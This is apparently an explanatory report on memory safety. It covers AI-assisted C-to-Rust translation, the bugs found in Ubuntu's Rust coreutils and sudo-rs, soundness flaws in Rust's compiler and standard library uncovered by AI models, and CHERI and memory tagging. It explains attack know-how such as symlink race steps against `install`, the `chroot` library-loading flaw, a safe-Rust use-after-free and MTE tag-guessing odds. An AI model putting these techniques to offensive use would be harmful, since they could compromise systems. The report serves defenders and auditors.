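SmartC2Rust, one of the tools that Wang and colleagues discuss, had worked on programs of up to about 4,000 lines. Wang and colleagues spent more than five days trying to translate their interpreters with it, but could not get a complete translation of any. At 23,271 lines, pocketpy is therefore a large step up in size for translation into Rust with no unsafe code. C2SaferRust has handled programs of up to 96,000 lines, but it leaves some unsafe code.

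Companies have taken on larger translations. The AI-written version of Bun that Anthropic put into Claude Code has more than a million lines of Rust. The developers translated it from Zig, a newer language than C that also leaves the programmer to manage memory, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work (Bun, 2026). Google has a project to move more than 800,000 lines of Zircon, Fuchsia's kernel, to Rust, according to iMagazine's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A kernel needs unsafe code to control the hardware, so the amount of unsafe code that remains will matter as much as the number of lines translated.

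The US defence research agency DARPA wants to automate the whole process. In 2024 it announced the TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust), which aims to produce Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write, and planned public competitions for tools based on language models. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's plans to improve decoding, the step in which a model chooses the next piece of text, and to test equivalence at large scale. Reboot's results suggest that such competitions should score tools on hidden tests, because almost every translation it finished passed all the tests the agents could see.

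### Code that resists translation

Programs with multiple threads are harder to translate and check. In C, a lock is separate from the data it protects, and programmers have to remember which lock goes with which data. Rust's standard lock contains the data, so the translator must work out these pairings. Differential fuzzing is also less reliable, because a program can behave differently on the same input when its threads run in a different order.

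C++ adds deep hierarchies of classes, in which one kind of object inherits data and behaviour from another. Rust has no direct equivalent. Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, explains that the developers of the Ladybird web browser rejected Rust in 2024 for this reason. They adopted it in February 2026, but only for parts of the browser. They began with the section of the JavaScript engine that reads programs and turns them into simple instructions, which was fairly self-contained and had extensive tests. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, quotes Kling as saying that the translation was "human-directed, not autonomous code generation". *Req2Rust* (2026) presents a system of agents for translating whole C++ projects into Rust.

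Some code cannot avoid unsafe operations, including drivers and fast JavaScript engines, which generate machine code while they run. Wang and colleagues exclude such engines because a subtle mistake in unsafe Rust written by an agent would be hard to detect automatically. For the picoc translation, a person had to decide which unsafe operating-system functions to wrap in safe code and which to drop, so even a successful translation can lose features.

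The last obstacle is the people who maintain the code. giflib's maintainers ask others not to change its design because "applications beyond counting would break if you did." Google avoided most of that risk by keeping the interface, and it published the translation as a separate project, giflib-rs. Somebody must now check whether each fix to one version also applies to the other. If the original maintainers don't know Rust, or don't want code that a model wrote, whoever adopted the translation must do that work.

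Google has the resources to do this for a library it depends on, but others may find it harder. Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor* proposes using AI to translate widely used open-source libraries that lack resources. These projects have the fewest people to review a translation or maintain it for years. Rewrites done without AI need review too, since Ubuntu's hand-written Rust command-line tools also changed behaviour that users relied on.

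## Ubuntu's Rust command-line tools: the bugs a rewrite can add

Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, has replaced some of the system's oldest C programs with Rust versions. The replaced programs are the core utilities, small commands such as `ls`, `cp` and `rm` that work with files and text, and `sudo`, which lets an authorised user run a command as root. Scripts throughout a Linux system call these commands, so a small change in one can break something seemingly unrelated.

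The C core utilities come from the GNU project and are about 40 years old. Their replacement, uutils, is a reimplementation whose programmers set out to reproduce what the GNU commands do, whereas Google converted giflib's existing C code.

Canonical announced the plan in March 2025, and Seager (2025), its vice-president of engineering, wrote in May that `sudo` would be replaced too. The main reason was security, not speed, according to *Ubuntu 26.10 полностью переводит Coreutils на Rust и лицензию MIT после аудита* (2026), and Canonical did not call the GNU tools outdated or unsafe. The case for replacing `sudo` was more direct, because a program that grants extra privileges is a valuable target, according to Ubuntu's *From LTS to LTS*.

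Both replacements became the default in Ubuntu 25.10, in October 2025. Canonical wanted people to use them for real work before version 26.04, which it would support for years. Ubuntu's *Migration to rust-coreutils in 25.10* explains that the GNU commands were kept available under new names, such as `gnucp` for `cp`.

### The `date` command and automatic updates

The command `date -r file` should print the time the file last changed, but in Ubuntu 25.10 it printed the current time. The program accepted the `-r` option, but the developers had not connected it to any code, according to OSTechNix.

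Ubuntu's automatic updater uses a file's age to decide whether an update is due. With the faulty `date`, the age always came out as zero, so the updates never ran, as Rainer-Harbach (2025) explained in *Unattended upgrades broken in 25.10 due to Rust coreutils date bug*. Canonical had already fixed `date`, but the affected machines could not receive that fix or any security patches automatically. In *Enabling updates on Ubuntu 25.10 systems*, Klode (2025) told their owners to install the fix by hand.

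Users found the fault because other things went wrong. fprietog (2025), in *[Ubuntu 25.10 Questing] rust coreutils "date -r file" returns a wrong date* described false warnings about changed files and a problem with a daily backup, with no error message. The fix included a test for this option. People discussing the fault believed that GNU's test suite had never had one.

### Vulnerabilities in sudo-rs

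In November 2025 Canonical fixed two vulnerabilities in sudo-rs, the Rust version of `sudo` (Ubuntu's *USN-7867-1*, 2025). One of them made a partly typed password appear on the screen if the user paused for too long. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-64170* (2025) rates its severity 3.8 out of 10.

The other fault affected systems that ask for the password of the account a user wants to act as, rather than the user's own. After a successful login, sudo-rs recorded the user's own account instead of the one whose password had been entered. A later command on the same terminal could then skip a password check that the system's policy required. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-64517* (2025) rates the fault 4.4.

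Ubuntu's *USN-7604-1* (2025) describes a worse bug from June in the original `sudo`, which let a local attacker run any command as root in some configurations. It was also a logic bug, so neither version's recent record is strong evidence about memory safety.

### What the audit found

Canonical reviews every package that Ubuntu installs by default. Its review of uutils raised serious concerns, so Canonical hired the security company Zellic, according to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Zellic examined the most security-sensitive tools and found 73 issues: 7 critical, 11 high, 29 medium and 26 low (Coopersmith, 2026, *Security audit of rust-coreutils*). A second round, on the remaining tools, found 40 more by March. Zellic also contributed 30 fixes itself.

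Of the 113 issues, 44 received entries in the CVE catalogue. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) describes all 44, none of which involves memory corruption. The table sorts them by main cause, though a few would fit in more than one row.

| Kind of fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Races with another user | 12 | `install` can overwrite a file the attacker chooses |
| Wrong permissions, owner or security label | 5 | `nohup` saves output where other users can read it |
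| Mishandling of text that is not valid UTF-8, the usual encoding | 5 | `comm` silently changes the data |
| Unreported failures | 3 | `chmod -R` reports success if the last file succeeds |
| Gaps in safeguards against mass deletion or changes | 3 | `rm -rf ./` empties the current directory |
| Wrong handling of symbolic links, without a race | 3 | `tail` prints a secret file put in place of a log |
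| Loading an attacker's code as root | 1 | `chroot` |
| Other wrong behaviour | 12 | `kill -1` tries to stop every process it can reach |

corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, an analysis by a Rust consultancy, calls the `chroot` bug the worst. This command runs a program with a chosen directory as its root directory, so that the program sees only the files inside. The Rust version switched to the new directory and then looked up the name of the user who should own the program. On Linux, that lookup can load code libraries from whatever is now the root directory. An attacker who could write there could supply a library, and `chroot` would run it with root's privileges. GNU's version looks up the user before it switches. Both orders are equally memory-safe.

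The audit missed a flaw in another tool, `stdbuf`. In August 2026, Funk reported in *uutils coreutils 'stdbuf' uses LD_PRELOAD on a world-writable temporary file* that the tool loaded a library from a temporary file. On a system with loose default permissions, other users could change that file before it was loaded. The affected packages included Fedora's and FreeBSD's.

### Swapping a file between two steps

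The 12 races in the table are mostly of a type known as time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU). A program checks or prepares a file by its path and then uses the same path again, and an attacker changes what the path leads to in between. The `install` command, which copies a program into place, did something like this:

```rust
fs::remove_file(dest)?;               // delete the old file
let mut out = File::create(dest)?;    // create a new file at that path
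io::copy(&mut source, &mut out)?;     // fill it
```

Suppose root runs `install` to update `/srv/app/tool`, and an attacker with an ordinary account can write to `/srv/app`. The attacker uses a symbolic link, a small file that redirects any program opening it to another path.

| Step | `install`, as root | Attacker | `/srv/app/tool` leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deletes the old file | | Nothing |
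| 2 | | Creates a link to `/etc/shadow` | `/etc/shadow` |
| 3 | Opens the path and empties the file | | `/etc/shadow` |
| 4 | Copies the new program | | `/etc/shadow` |

The file `/etc/shadow` holds the system's password data. The attacker doesn't have permission to change it, but `install` is running as root, so it overwrites the file for the attacker.

The Rust compiler accepts this code because Rust's rules cover only memory inside one program. The variable `dest` holds a path, which Rust treats as a sequence of bytes in that memory. The borrow checker prevents the program from freeing or changing those bytes while it is still using them, but it can't prevent another process from changing the directory on disk. Rust's protection against two threads changing the same data is also limited to the program's own memory.

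The repair is to make the check and the action a single request to the kernel:

```rust
let mut out = OpenOptions::new().write(true).create_new(true).open(dest)?;
```

With `create_new`, the kernel returns an error if anything already exists at the path, including a link. For other operations, a program can open a directory once and keep its file descriptor, a number that the kernel ties to that directory. The program can then use paths relative to the descriptor, which still refers to the same directory if somebody renames it.

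This mistake may even be easier to make in Rust. corrode notes that the most convenient functions in Rust's standard library take a path and look it up again on every call, while C programmers more naturally use descriptors. Permissions raise a similar problem. Funk traced `mkfifo`, which creates a channel between programs, and found that the Rust version created the channel with loose permissions and then tightened them. GNU's version sets the right permissions from the start.

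People disagreed about how much these races matter. OSV's *GHSA-9gh9-hwpr-rvqq* (2026) rates the `mkfifo` race 7.0 (high). Jakub Wilk objected that the swap cannot work in `/tmp`, where Linux stops users from deleting each other's files, and doubted that it was a vulnerability at all. Schwartz (2026), in *Re: uutils coreutils CVEs*, replied that a bug is still a bug even if another defence might block it. Wilk's point narrows the danger to cases where the victim works in a directory that the attacker controls. That rarely happens on a personal laptop, but administrators' scripts on shared servers may well do it.

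Canonical kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in Ubuntu 26.04 because of the race conditions. In June 2026, uutils 0.9.0 added a module for copying files safely and corrected `chroot` and `nohup`, according to heise online's *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0*. Ubuntu 26.10 then replaced the last three GNU commands, as Rudra (2026) reported in *Ubuntu's Rustification Has a New Milestone! Coreutils Migration is Complete*. Fixes took time to reach existing users, and in May Funk still found three of the published faults on a fully updated copy of 26.04.

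### Whether the old tools were safer

The GNU tools have had at least ten memory errors since 2021, in code that people had used for decades. corrode lists eight of them, along with a crash in `ls`. CERT Polska (2026) announced the other two in July, an out-of-bounds read in `uniq` and a heap overflow in `unexpand`.

But few of them look useful to an attacker. Exploiting the overflow in `unexpand` requires supplying an enormous number as one of the command's options, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56392* (2026) rates its severity as low. When a similar bug in `sort` became public, Simon McVittie asked how an attacker would trigger it, in an exchange that Coopersmith (2025) continued in *Re: CVE-2025-5278*. An attacker who can choose a command's options on your machine can often already run their own commands.

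corrode found no memory errors in the Rust tools over a comparable period, while acknowledging that the audit may have missed some. A GNU maintainer disputed the zero. The example appears to have been a soundness bug that nothing in the tools could trigger.

The totals of 44 and ten aren't comparable, because Zellic was paid to search young code for months, while GNU's list consists of whatever people happened to report. The kinds of bug are more informative. The Rust tools eliminated memory errors, which were a minor danger in these programs, but introduced logic bugs, some of which could give an attacker control of the whole machine or wreck it.

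The uutils maintainers reply in their release notes, *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0 Release*, that many of the CVEs are differences from GNU's behaviour, and that matching GNU resolves them. The CVE descriptions support this, since 14 of the 44 explicitly contrast the Rust tool with GNU's. But such differences can be dangerous because scripts depend on what GNU does. Canonical calls the migration "a success overall".

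A rewrite loses the benefit of years of bug fixing in the old code, which the half-life model from the Android case can illustrate. In the invented example there, about three of the 100 bugs that older tools could find were left after 15 years. Suppose 70 of the 100 were memory errors. A Rust rewrite that prevents all 70 but makes the other 30 mistakes again starts with more than ten times as many bugs as the old code now has. At the same half-life, it would need about ten years to get down to three. The model understates the case for the rewrite in a program that reads strangers' data, because it treats all bugs as equally serious and ignores those that older tools could not find. An audit can also greatly shorten the ten years.

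The rewrite also added other people's code. In the discussion under Canonical's update, a user counted 409 third-party packages bundled with the Rust tools and asked whether anyone had audited them. A Canonical developer described a system that records these packages, which helps find known vulnerabilities but not new ones.

### Lessons for rewrites by AI

Much of what the GNU tools do right is recorded only in their code. An AI model that translates the C directly has details, such as `chroot` looking up the user first, that a reimplementation based on outside behaviour lacks. But the reason for that order may not be in the C, so a model asked for tidy, idiomatic Rust could swap two steps or replace a careful series of descriptor calls with one convenient function that takes a path.

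Tests may not catch the bugs a rewrite adds. uutils runs GNU's own test suite, and when it moved to a newer version with 25 more tests, failures rose from 21 to 56. The maintainers attribute the rise to the new tests and report no regressions. But 25 new tests can account for at most 25 of the 35 extra failures, so GNU probably changed some older tests too. After 40 years, GNU is still adding to the suite that defines correct behaviour.

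Differential fuzzing, which Google used on giflib, would find many of the 44 faults if it compared exit codes and file permissions as well as output, and tested full disks and badly encoded names. The `chmod -R` fault appears only when the command fails on an early file and succeeds on the last one. The races are harder to find, because the old and new programs leave identical files when nobody interferes. Comparing the requests each program makes to the kernel, as Funk did with `mkfifo`, would expose many of them, and a harness could do this automatically for every command.

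Attackers can run the same comparison. Once a rewrite replaces a well-known program, any difference between the two may indicate a vulnerability, and AI models that can find logic bugs can sort through the differences with little effort. Defenders can use models too. Trail of Bits' *Rust-proof your code with our new Testing Handbook chapter* (2026) describes an AI reviewer for Rust that looks for more than a dozen kinds of bug before a human audit.

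Canonical ran a trial release and a four-month audit and kept the GNU tools as a fallback, yet it still shipped the `date` fault. AI can rewrite hundreds of libraries much faster than anyone can test and audit each one that thoroughly. It therefore makes sense to start with programs like giflib, where strangers supply the input and a memory error can give them control, and to leave tools like `cp` until somebody can check how they interact with the rest of the system.

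## Rust's compiler and standard library: where the safety guarantee fails

Rust promises that code without the `unsafe` keyword will not corrupt memory, and none of the 44 catalogued faults in Ubuntu's Rust tools did. This guarantee holds only if the compiler and all the unsafe code a program depends on are correct. *RUDRA*, a paper by Bae, Kim and colleagues on a tool that searches Rust packages for memory errors, warns that a single bug in any unsafe code breaks the guarantee for the whole program.

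A soundness bug is a flaw in a language, compiler or library that lets code accepted as safe break memory safety. C has no real equivalent. A C function such as `memcpy` relies on its caller to pass valid pointers and lengths, so a wrong length is the caller's bug. In Rust, no safe code should be able to corrupt memory by calling a library function offered as safe. If any safe code can, the library is at fault, even if no real program makes that call. Kobzol therefore warns against comparing the number of memory-safety reports in Rust and C software, because programmers treat potential vulnerabilities differently in the two languages.

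### Three kinds of misplaced trust

In November 2026, Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported several memory-safety bugs in Rust's standard library. Code written entirely in safe Rust could trigger some of them. The lab found the bugs with Hyenas, the research version of MDASH, Microsoft's AI vulnerability scanner. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes three patterns that the bugs follow, and in each one unsafe code relies on something it shouldn't.

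One pattern is to trust code that the library's user supplies. The following function is an invented example. It collects bytes from an iterator, an object that hands out items one at a time:

```rust
pub fn collect_bytes<I: ExactSizeIterator<Item = u8>>(items: I) -> Vec<u8> {
    let n = items.len();                    // the caller's code supplies n
    let mut out: Vec<u8> = Vec::with_capacity(n);
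    let p = out.as_mut_ptr();
    let mut i = 0;
    for item in items {
        unsafe { p.add(i).write(item) };    // nothing checks that i < n
        i += 1;
    }
    unsafe { out.set_len(i) };
    out
}
```

Safe Rust code can define an iterator whose `len` returns 1 but which yields 1,000 bytes. Given this iterator, `collect_bytes` sets aside room for one byte and writes the other 999 past the end of the buffer. The caller's `len` is wrong, but the caller used no unsafe code, so the soundness bug is in `collect_bytes`. Adding each byte with `push` would fix the bug, because `push` checks for room every time. Those checks take time, so library authors might be tempted to rely on the reported length instead.

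Unsafe code can also break memory safety when code it calls panics. Suppose a function replaces every item in a list with the result of a calculation that the caller supplies. For each item, it makes a raw copy, passes the copy to the calculation and writes the result back into the list. While the calculation runs, the item has two owners, the list and the calculation. If the calculation panics, Rust frees the same memory twice, once for each owner.

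The last pattern is trust in the underlying system. For example, a library might ask the operating system to fill a buffer and then accept the reported number of bytes without checking it. Rust can't control everything at this boundary. On Linux, a program can overwrite its own memory by using ordinary safe file functions to write to the special file `/proc/self/mem`. Rust's documentation treats this as outside the safety guarantee.

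Rust programmers have known about the first two patterns for years. Bae concludes that these patterns are still difficult, while bugs at the system boundary are now within reach. A bug in the standard library has to be fixed only once, but Rust normally copies the library into each program it compiles. The fix protects a program's users only after the developers rebuild the program and the users install the new version.

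### Anthropic's search for logic bugs

A soundness bug in a compiler is a logic bug. The compiler doesn't crash when it accepts a program it should reject, so a fuzzer that checks for crashes won't detect the bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs.

In agentic code review, the model reads the source code, works out what rules the code should obey and tests suspected bugs. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to show that the code always obeys a rule. A step that fails points to a possible bug, much as the proof about `handle` failed at the faulty line. No proof assistant checks the argument, so even a successful one doesn't guarantee that the code obeys the rule. The researchers also tried fuzzing with a model's help, and symbolic execution, in which an engine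 runs the program on symbols such as *n* instead of actual values and calculates which values would lead to a given result.

The test set consisted of 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*). Nine came from the SQLite database, eight from the Rust PNG library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. Claude Mythos 5 received the unpatched code and had to find an input that produced different results in the patched and unpatched versions. It had three runs per bug with each method and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. In the blind trials the model had to infer which rule the code broke, while in the informed trials the researchers supplied the rule.

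| Method | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 bugs overstates the value of symbolic execution, because the model found them by reading the source code and the engine confirmed only two of them. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, since newer models recall some of the old bugs, as Antipov (2026) notes in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*.

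Those runs also turned up 316 bugs outside the test set, of which 189 were already known or fixed. Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

In a separate search of current software, the model reviewed code and found a flaw in a macOS helper program that runs as root. The flaw let any local user change the owner of system files and then take over the machine. Apple called the cause a race condition. The model also found that an attacker could swap the firmware of Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips, after the chip checked it but before the chip loaded it. This is the same kind of mistake as the one in Ubuntu's `install` command, and memory safety does not prevent it.

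Telling the model which rule is broken makes its task much easier, so the informed scores are a poor guide to most software, where nobody has written the rules down. Compilers are an exception because the rule is known in advance. In Rust's case, no program the compiler accepts as safe may corrupt memory. That may be why informal proofs worked so well when Anthropic used them on the Rust compiler.

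### Safe programs that read freed memory

Anthropic asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is type-safe, and the attempt produced several dozen counterexamples, some of which Rust's developers have already fixed. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that puts a boxed (heap-allocated) integer inside a two-dimensional array, then takes a reference to an element with an expression of the form `&mut grid[0][…]`. The second index is a block of code that moves the inner array out of the grid and frees it. The borrow checker doesn't connect this with the reference being taken, so the program ends up with a reference to freed memory.

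The compiler has had this fault since April 2019, when its developers enabled a more flexible way of working out how long a borrow lasts. The bug report dates from August 4, 2026, and was still open on December 3, along with about 178 similar soundness issues. Nicholas Carlini, who ran the search, is not a Rust expert, and he got experienced Rust developers to confirm the example before he filed the report. He is holding back more candidates until they get the same check, because he doesn't want to flood the project with poor reports.

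An even older bug came to light in October, in a report by jsnell, *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*. It involves lifetimes, the compiler's record of how long each reference stays valid. The lifetime `'static` means until the program ends. A short program shows the problem:

```rust
struct Keeper<T: 'static>(Option<T>);   // may hold only data that can last forever

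impl<T: 'static> Drop for Keeper<T> {
    fn drop(&mut self) { /* could save the contents in a global variable */ }
}

fn main() {
    let name = String::from("temporary");
    let mut k = Keeper(None);
    k.0 = Some(&name);                  // the compiler should reject this
}
```

The string `name` lasts only until `main` ends, so a `Keeper` shouldn't hold a reference to it, but the compiler accepts the assignment. When `main` ends, Rust first runs the `drop` function of `k`, which can save the reference somewhere permanent because the declaration permits it. Rust then frees `name`, leaving the saved reference pointing at freed memory. jsnell's full version printed a different string instead of the saved text. The program had created that string later and had probably stored it in the same place.

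Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, reports that the Rust project gave the bug high priority but not the highest. Its developers reasoned that a bug nobody had found in 11 years "cannot actually be that easy to hit", and that exploiting it takes a deliberately malicious `drop` function. They are redesigning the parts of the compiler that check types and lifetimes, which should reduce the number of such bugs.

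### Which soundness bugs an attacker can use

To exploit either compiler bug, an attacker has to write Rust code that the victim compiles. Such an attacker rarely needs the bug, since ordinary safe code can already read the program's files and send them over the network. The bugs matter most where people rely on the absence of unsafe code as a security barrier. For instance, a website might compile and run Rust from strangers, or a reviewer might approve a new package because it has no unsafe blocks. RedLeaf, a research operating system, uses Rust's rules instead of hardware to keep parts of the system apart. The setting `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` doesn't block these bugs, because the programs that trigger them contain no unsafe code.

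Some library bugs are easier for an outsider to trigger. An outsider usually can't supply a false `len`, because it is part of the program's code, but can often make a program panic, as with the Rust version of `handle`. If such a panic happened while unsafe code had left an item with two owners, the outsider's message could cause the double free.

The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier does a job close to the Rust compiler's. eBPF lets users run small programs inside the kernel, for example to filter network traffic, and the verifier must first reject any program that could access memory it shouldn't. Unlike the compiler, it routinely checks code that an attacker may well have written, so it must handle even the most contrived programs correctly. Claude's informal proofs exposed more than 100 soundness bugs in the verifier.

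One of them, CVE-2026-98041, had let local users gain extra privileges since 2020. Antipov explains that the verifier assumed a certain pointer was never null (zero), even in a 32-bit comparison. Such a comparison checks only half of a 64-bit address, and that half can be zero when the whole address is not. The verifier could therefore be wrong about the result, and it approved a dangerous read. Kernel developers have fixed this bug and have been releasing fixes for others. Many Linux systems let only privileged users load eBPF programs, which limits who can exploit the remaining bugs. A soundness bug in the verifier also doesn't always lead to a working attack.

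A virtual machine monitor runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Cloud companies rent those machines to strangers, so its users can be trusted even less. In April, Mythos Preview found a memory bug in a monitor that was in production use and written in a memory-safe language. The monitor needed unsafe operations to work with the hardware, and a flaw in one of them let a hostile virtual machine write outside an object's bounds in the host's memory.

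Carlini and colleagues say crashing the host this way would be easy, and the bug could conceivably form part of a longer attack. Mythos Preview did not produce a working exploit, though its three successors might. Anthropic withheld the monitor's name and published only a cryptographic fingerprint of its evidence. It promised to release the details within 135 days of reporting the bug, but was still withholding them in July 2026.

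This is the most worrying of these cases for anyone who chooses Rust for security, even without an exploit. The attacker needs only a rented virtual machine, not source code access or unusual privileges. Android's record suggests that such bugs are rare, but a monitor needs a larger share of unsafe code than most programs do.

### Proofs about Rust itself

Formal verification can reduce how much of Rust programmers have to take on trust. The best-known early result is RustBelt, which researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and their collaborators published in 2018. They used the proof assistant now called Rocq to prove that a simplified version of Rust is memory-safe. They also defined a condition that a library with unsafe code must meet so that no safe program can break memory safety by using it, and proved that simplified versions of several standard types, including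 `Rc` and `RefCell`, meet this condition.

RustBelt's proof is about a mathematical model of the language. The compiler is a separate, much larger program that can fail to follow the model, so the new compiler bugs don't contradict the proof.

In 2024, Amazon and the Rust Foundation launched an open challenge to verify the standard library's actual code. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes it as the largest verification campaign reported for any software library. Volunteers write proofs with several tools. The proofs run automatically on a copy of the library whenever it changes, so an edit that breaks a proof is detected immediately.

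These proofs would catch the mistake in `collect_bytes`. Proving that each write is safe requires showing that `i` < `n`. But `n` comes from the caller's `len`, which could return any number, so the proof fails at the unsafe line. The campaign covers only some kinds of invalid behaviour, including out-of-bounds access, dangling pointers and the use of uninitialised memory.

Other tools prove properties of ordinary Rust programs. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, is excited about Verus, Creusot and Aeneas, and about the proof assistant Lean. With Verus and Creusot, programmers write specifications next to their Rust code, and automatic provers try to show that the code meets them. Aeneas translates Rust into a form that proof assistants such as Lean can work with. Such proofs can rule out logic bugs that Rust's own rules don't cover. But Verus and Creusot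 rely on the borrow checker being correct, so a soundness bug in the compiler could undermine their proofs too.

For claims that no tool can check mechanically, Matsakis has an AI agent record its reasoning and list the files it relied on. If one of those files changes, an automatic check fails and the agent has to reconsider. Other agents can review the reasoning later and may notice what the first one missed. This is much weaker than a formal proof, but Anthropic's results suggest that models are now good enough at informal reasoning for such reviews to find real bugs.

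Even a perfect borrow checker wouldn't protect against bugs in LLVM, which Rust uses to turn programs into machine instructions. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, a compiler engineer describes spending more than $10,000 in one afternoon on AI agents that searched LLVM's code. The agents found hundreds of plausible bugs, including many that make LLVM produce wrong instructions from correct code. Clang, a widely used C compiler, is also built on LLVM, so staying with C doesn't avoid these bugs.

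## CHERI, memory tagging and Fil-C: making C code safe without rewriting it

Even a program written in Rust usually depends on some C code, and most existing C will not be translated soon. Another approach is to keep the source code and catch its memory errors while the program runs. CHERI, memory tagging and Fil-C all do this by attaching information to each C pointer beyond its address. CHERI and Fil-C record exactly which object the pointer may access. Memory tagging adds only a four-bit label, which has much less overhead but lets some invalid accesses through.

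### CHERI capabilities

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. It replaces pointers with capabilities, which the processor checks on every access. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes the format on Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI chip. A capability has 128 bits, plus one that marks it as valid. Half of the 128 bits hold the address, and the other half hold the limits of the memory the pointer may reach, its permissions (such as reading or writing) and an object type. Two full addresses would not fit in that second half, so CHERI compresses the limits and has to round them for very large objects.

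If a program writes ordinary data over a capability, the processor clears the validity bit, and any later attempt to use the capability fails. A program can make a new capability only from one it already has, and the new one can never give access to more memory or allow more operations than the original. The processor therefore treats bytes sent by an attacker as ordinary data, even if they look like a pointer.

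CheriBSD is a version of FreeBSD for CHERI. In a kernel that uses capabilities throughout, the 128-byte buffer that Mythos Preview overflowed in FreeBSD's file server would have a capability covering only that buffer. The processor would stop the copy at the first byte past the end. The kernel would probably crash, but the attacker could not reach the return address.

Bounds do not prevent use after free, because an old capability stays valid after `free`. CheriBSD's allocator therefore holds freed blocks back until it has swept through memory and invalidated every capability that points to them. *CHERI-D* (2026) reports that this method, Cornucopia Reloaded, slowed a set of standard benchmarks by 13.3 percent on average, on top of CHERI's own overhead. *PICASSO* (2026) reports a slowdown of 11 percent for Cornucopia Reloaded and 5 percent for its own method. CHERI-D, which gives each object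 an identifier, had a 1.6 percent slowdown in its developers' tests, although it was slower than Cornucopia Reloaded on one benchmark. Both new methods need changes to the processor and have run only on prototypes.

### Running C programs on CHERI

Most C code needs only recompiling, but some programs treat pointers in ways that CHERI forbids:

```c
long saved = (long)p;       // keeps the address, loses everything else
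char *q = (char *)saved;    // q has no valid capability
*q = 'x';                   // the processor stops the program here
```

The usual repair is to declare `saved` as `uintptr_t`, an integer type that CHERI compilers make large enough to hold a whole capability. Older code often needs such repairs. *PoisonCap* (2026) reports that several programs in a well-known benchmark suite needed fixes before they would run. Interpreters are harder to adapt because they often store either a pointer or a small number in the same machine word. *Pitfalls in VM Implementation on CHERI* (2026) describes a port of the Ruby interpreter that needed workarounds, which made it somewhat slower. A program can also run in a hybrid mode, where only the pointers the programmer marks are capabilities, but the unmarked ones then lack individual bounds.

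Meignan--Masson and colleagues moved six database systems to CHERI, including SQLite and MySQL, and measured slowdowns of 20 to 60 percent. One reason is that a 64-byte processor cache line holds eight ordinary pointers but only four capabilities, CHERI's larger pointers, so programs that follow long chains of pointers wait for memory more often. Linked lists slowed down more than B+ trees, which keep many entries side by side.

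Morello is an Arm research design from 2021, so a commercial one might do better. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, call CHERI's effect on performance "understudied" and have built a detailed simulator so designers can compare processors before making them.

### Which CHERI chips exist

Phones, laptops and servers with CHERI are not yet on general sale. Morello is a server-class processor built only for research. The commercial work is on microcontrollers, the small chips inside appliances and industrial equipment, and uses CHERIoT, a version of CHERI that Microsoft Research developed.

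CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), written by a co-founder of the chip's manufacturer, SCI Semiconductor, announced the first CHERIoT chip in March. ICENI runs at up to 250 MHz and reliably stops overflows and use after free. By September the company had orders worth more than £2 million and had raised £5 million to increase production, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026). It also has a distributor, Astute Group, but in November Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the chips as in development. Sonata boards, which imitate a CHERIoT chip on reprogrammable hardware, have been on sale since at least April 2025, according to The Manila Times (2025).

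Larger computers may follow once there is a common standard. RISC-V is an open processor design that any manufacturer can use, and CHERIoT (2025) reported that RISC-V International, the design's governing body, was standardising a CHERI version. The specification covers both 32-bit and 64-bit processors.

CHERI could also help Rust programs. SCI Semiconductor (2026) points out that a CHERI processor checks unsafe Rust and any C libraries as strictly as everything else. It would stop an out-of-bounds write like the one Mythos Preview found in the virtual machine monitor at the edge of the object.

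### Memory tagging

Arm published its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019. The processor gives every 16-byte block of memory a 4-bit tag and keeps another in the unused top bits of each pointer. When a program reads or writes memory, the two tags must match. The allocator picks a tag when it hands out memory and changes the tag when the memory is freed or reused, so an old pointer normally stops working.

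Four bits allow 16 tags. If the tags are random, a wrong pointer has the right one by luck 1 time in 16, or 6.25 percent. If an attacker can try again and the tags are random each time, the chance that at least one of *k* tries passes is

1 − (15/16)<sup>*k*</sup>

| Tries | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 11 | 51% |
| 16 | 64% |
| 47 | 95% |

An exploit that must pass two independent checks succeeds only once in 256 attempts, and one that must pass three, once in 4,096.

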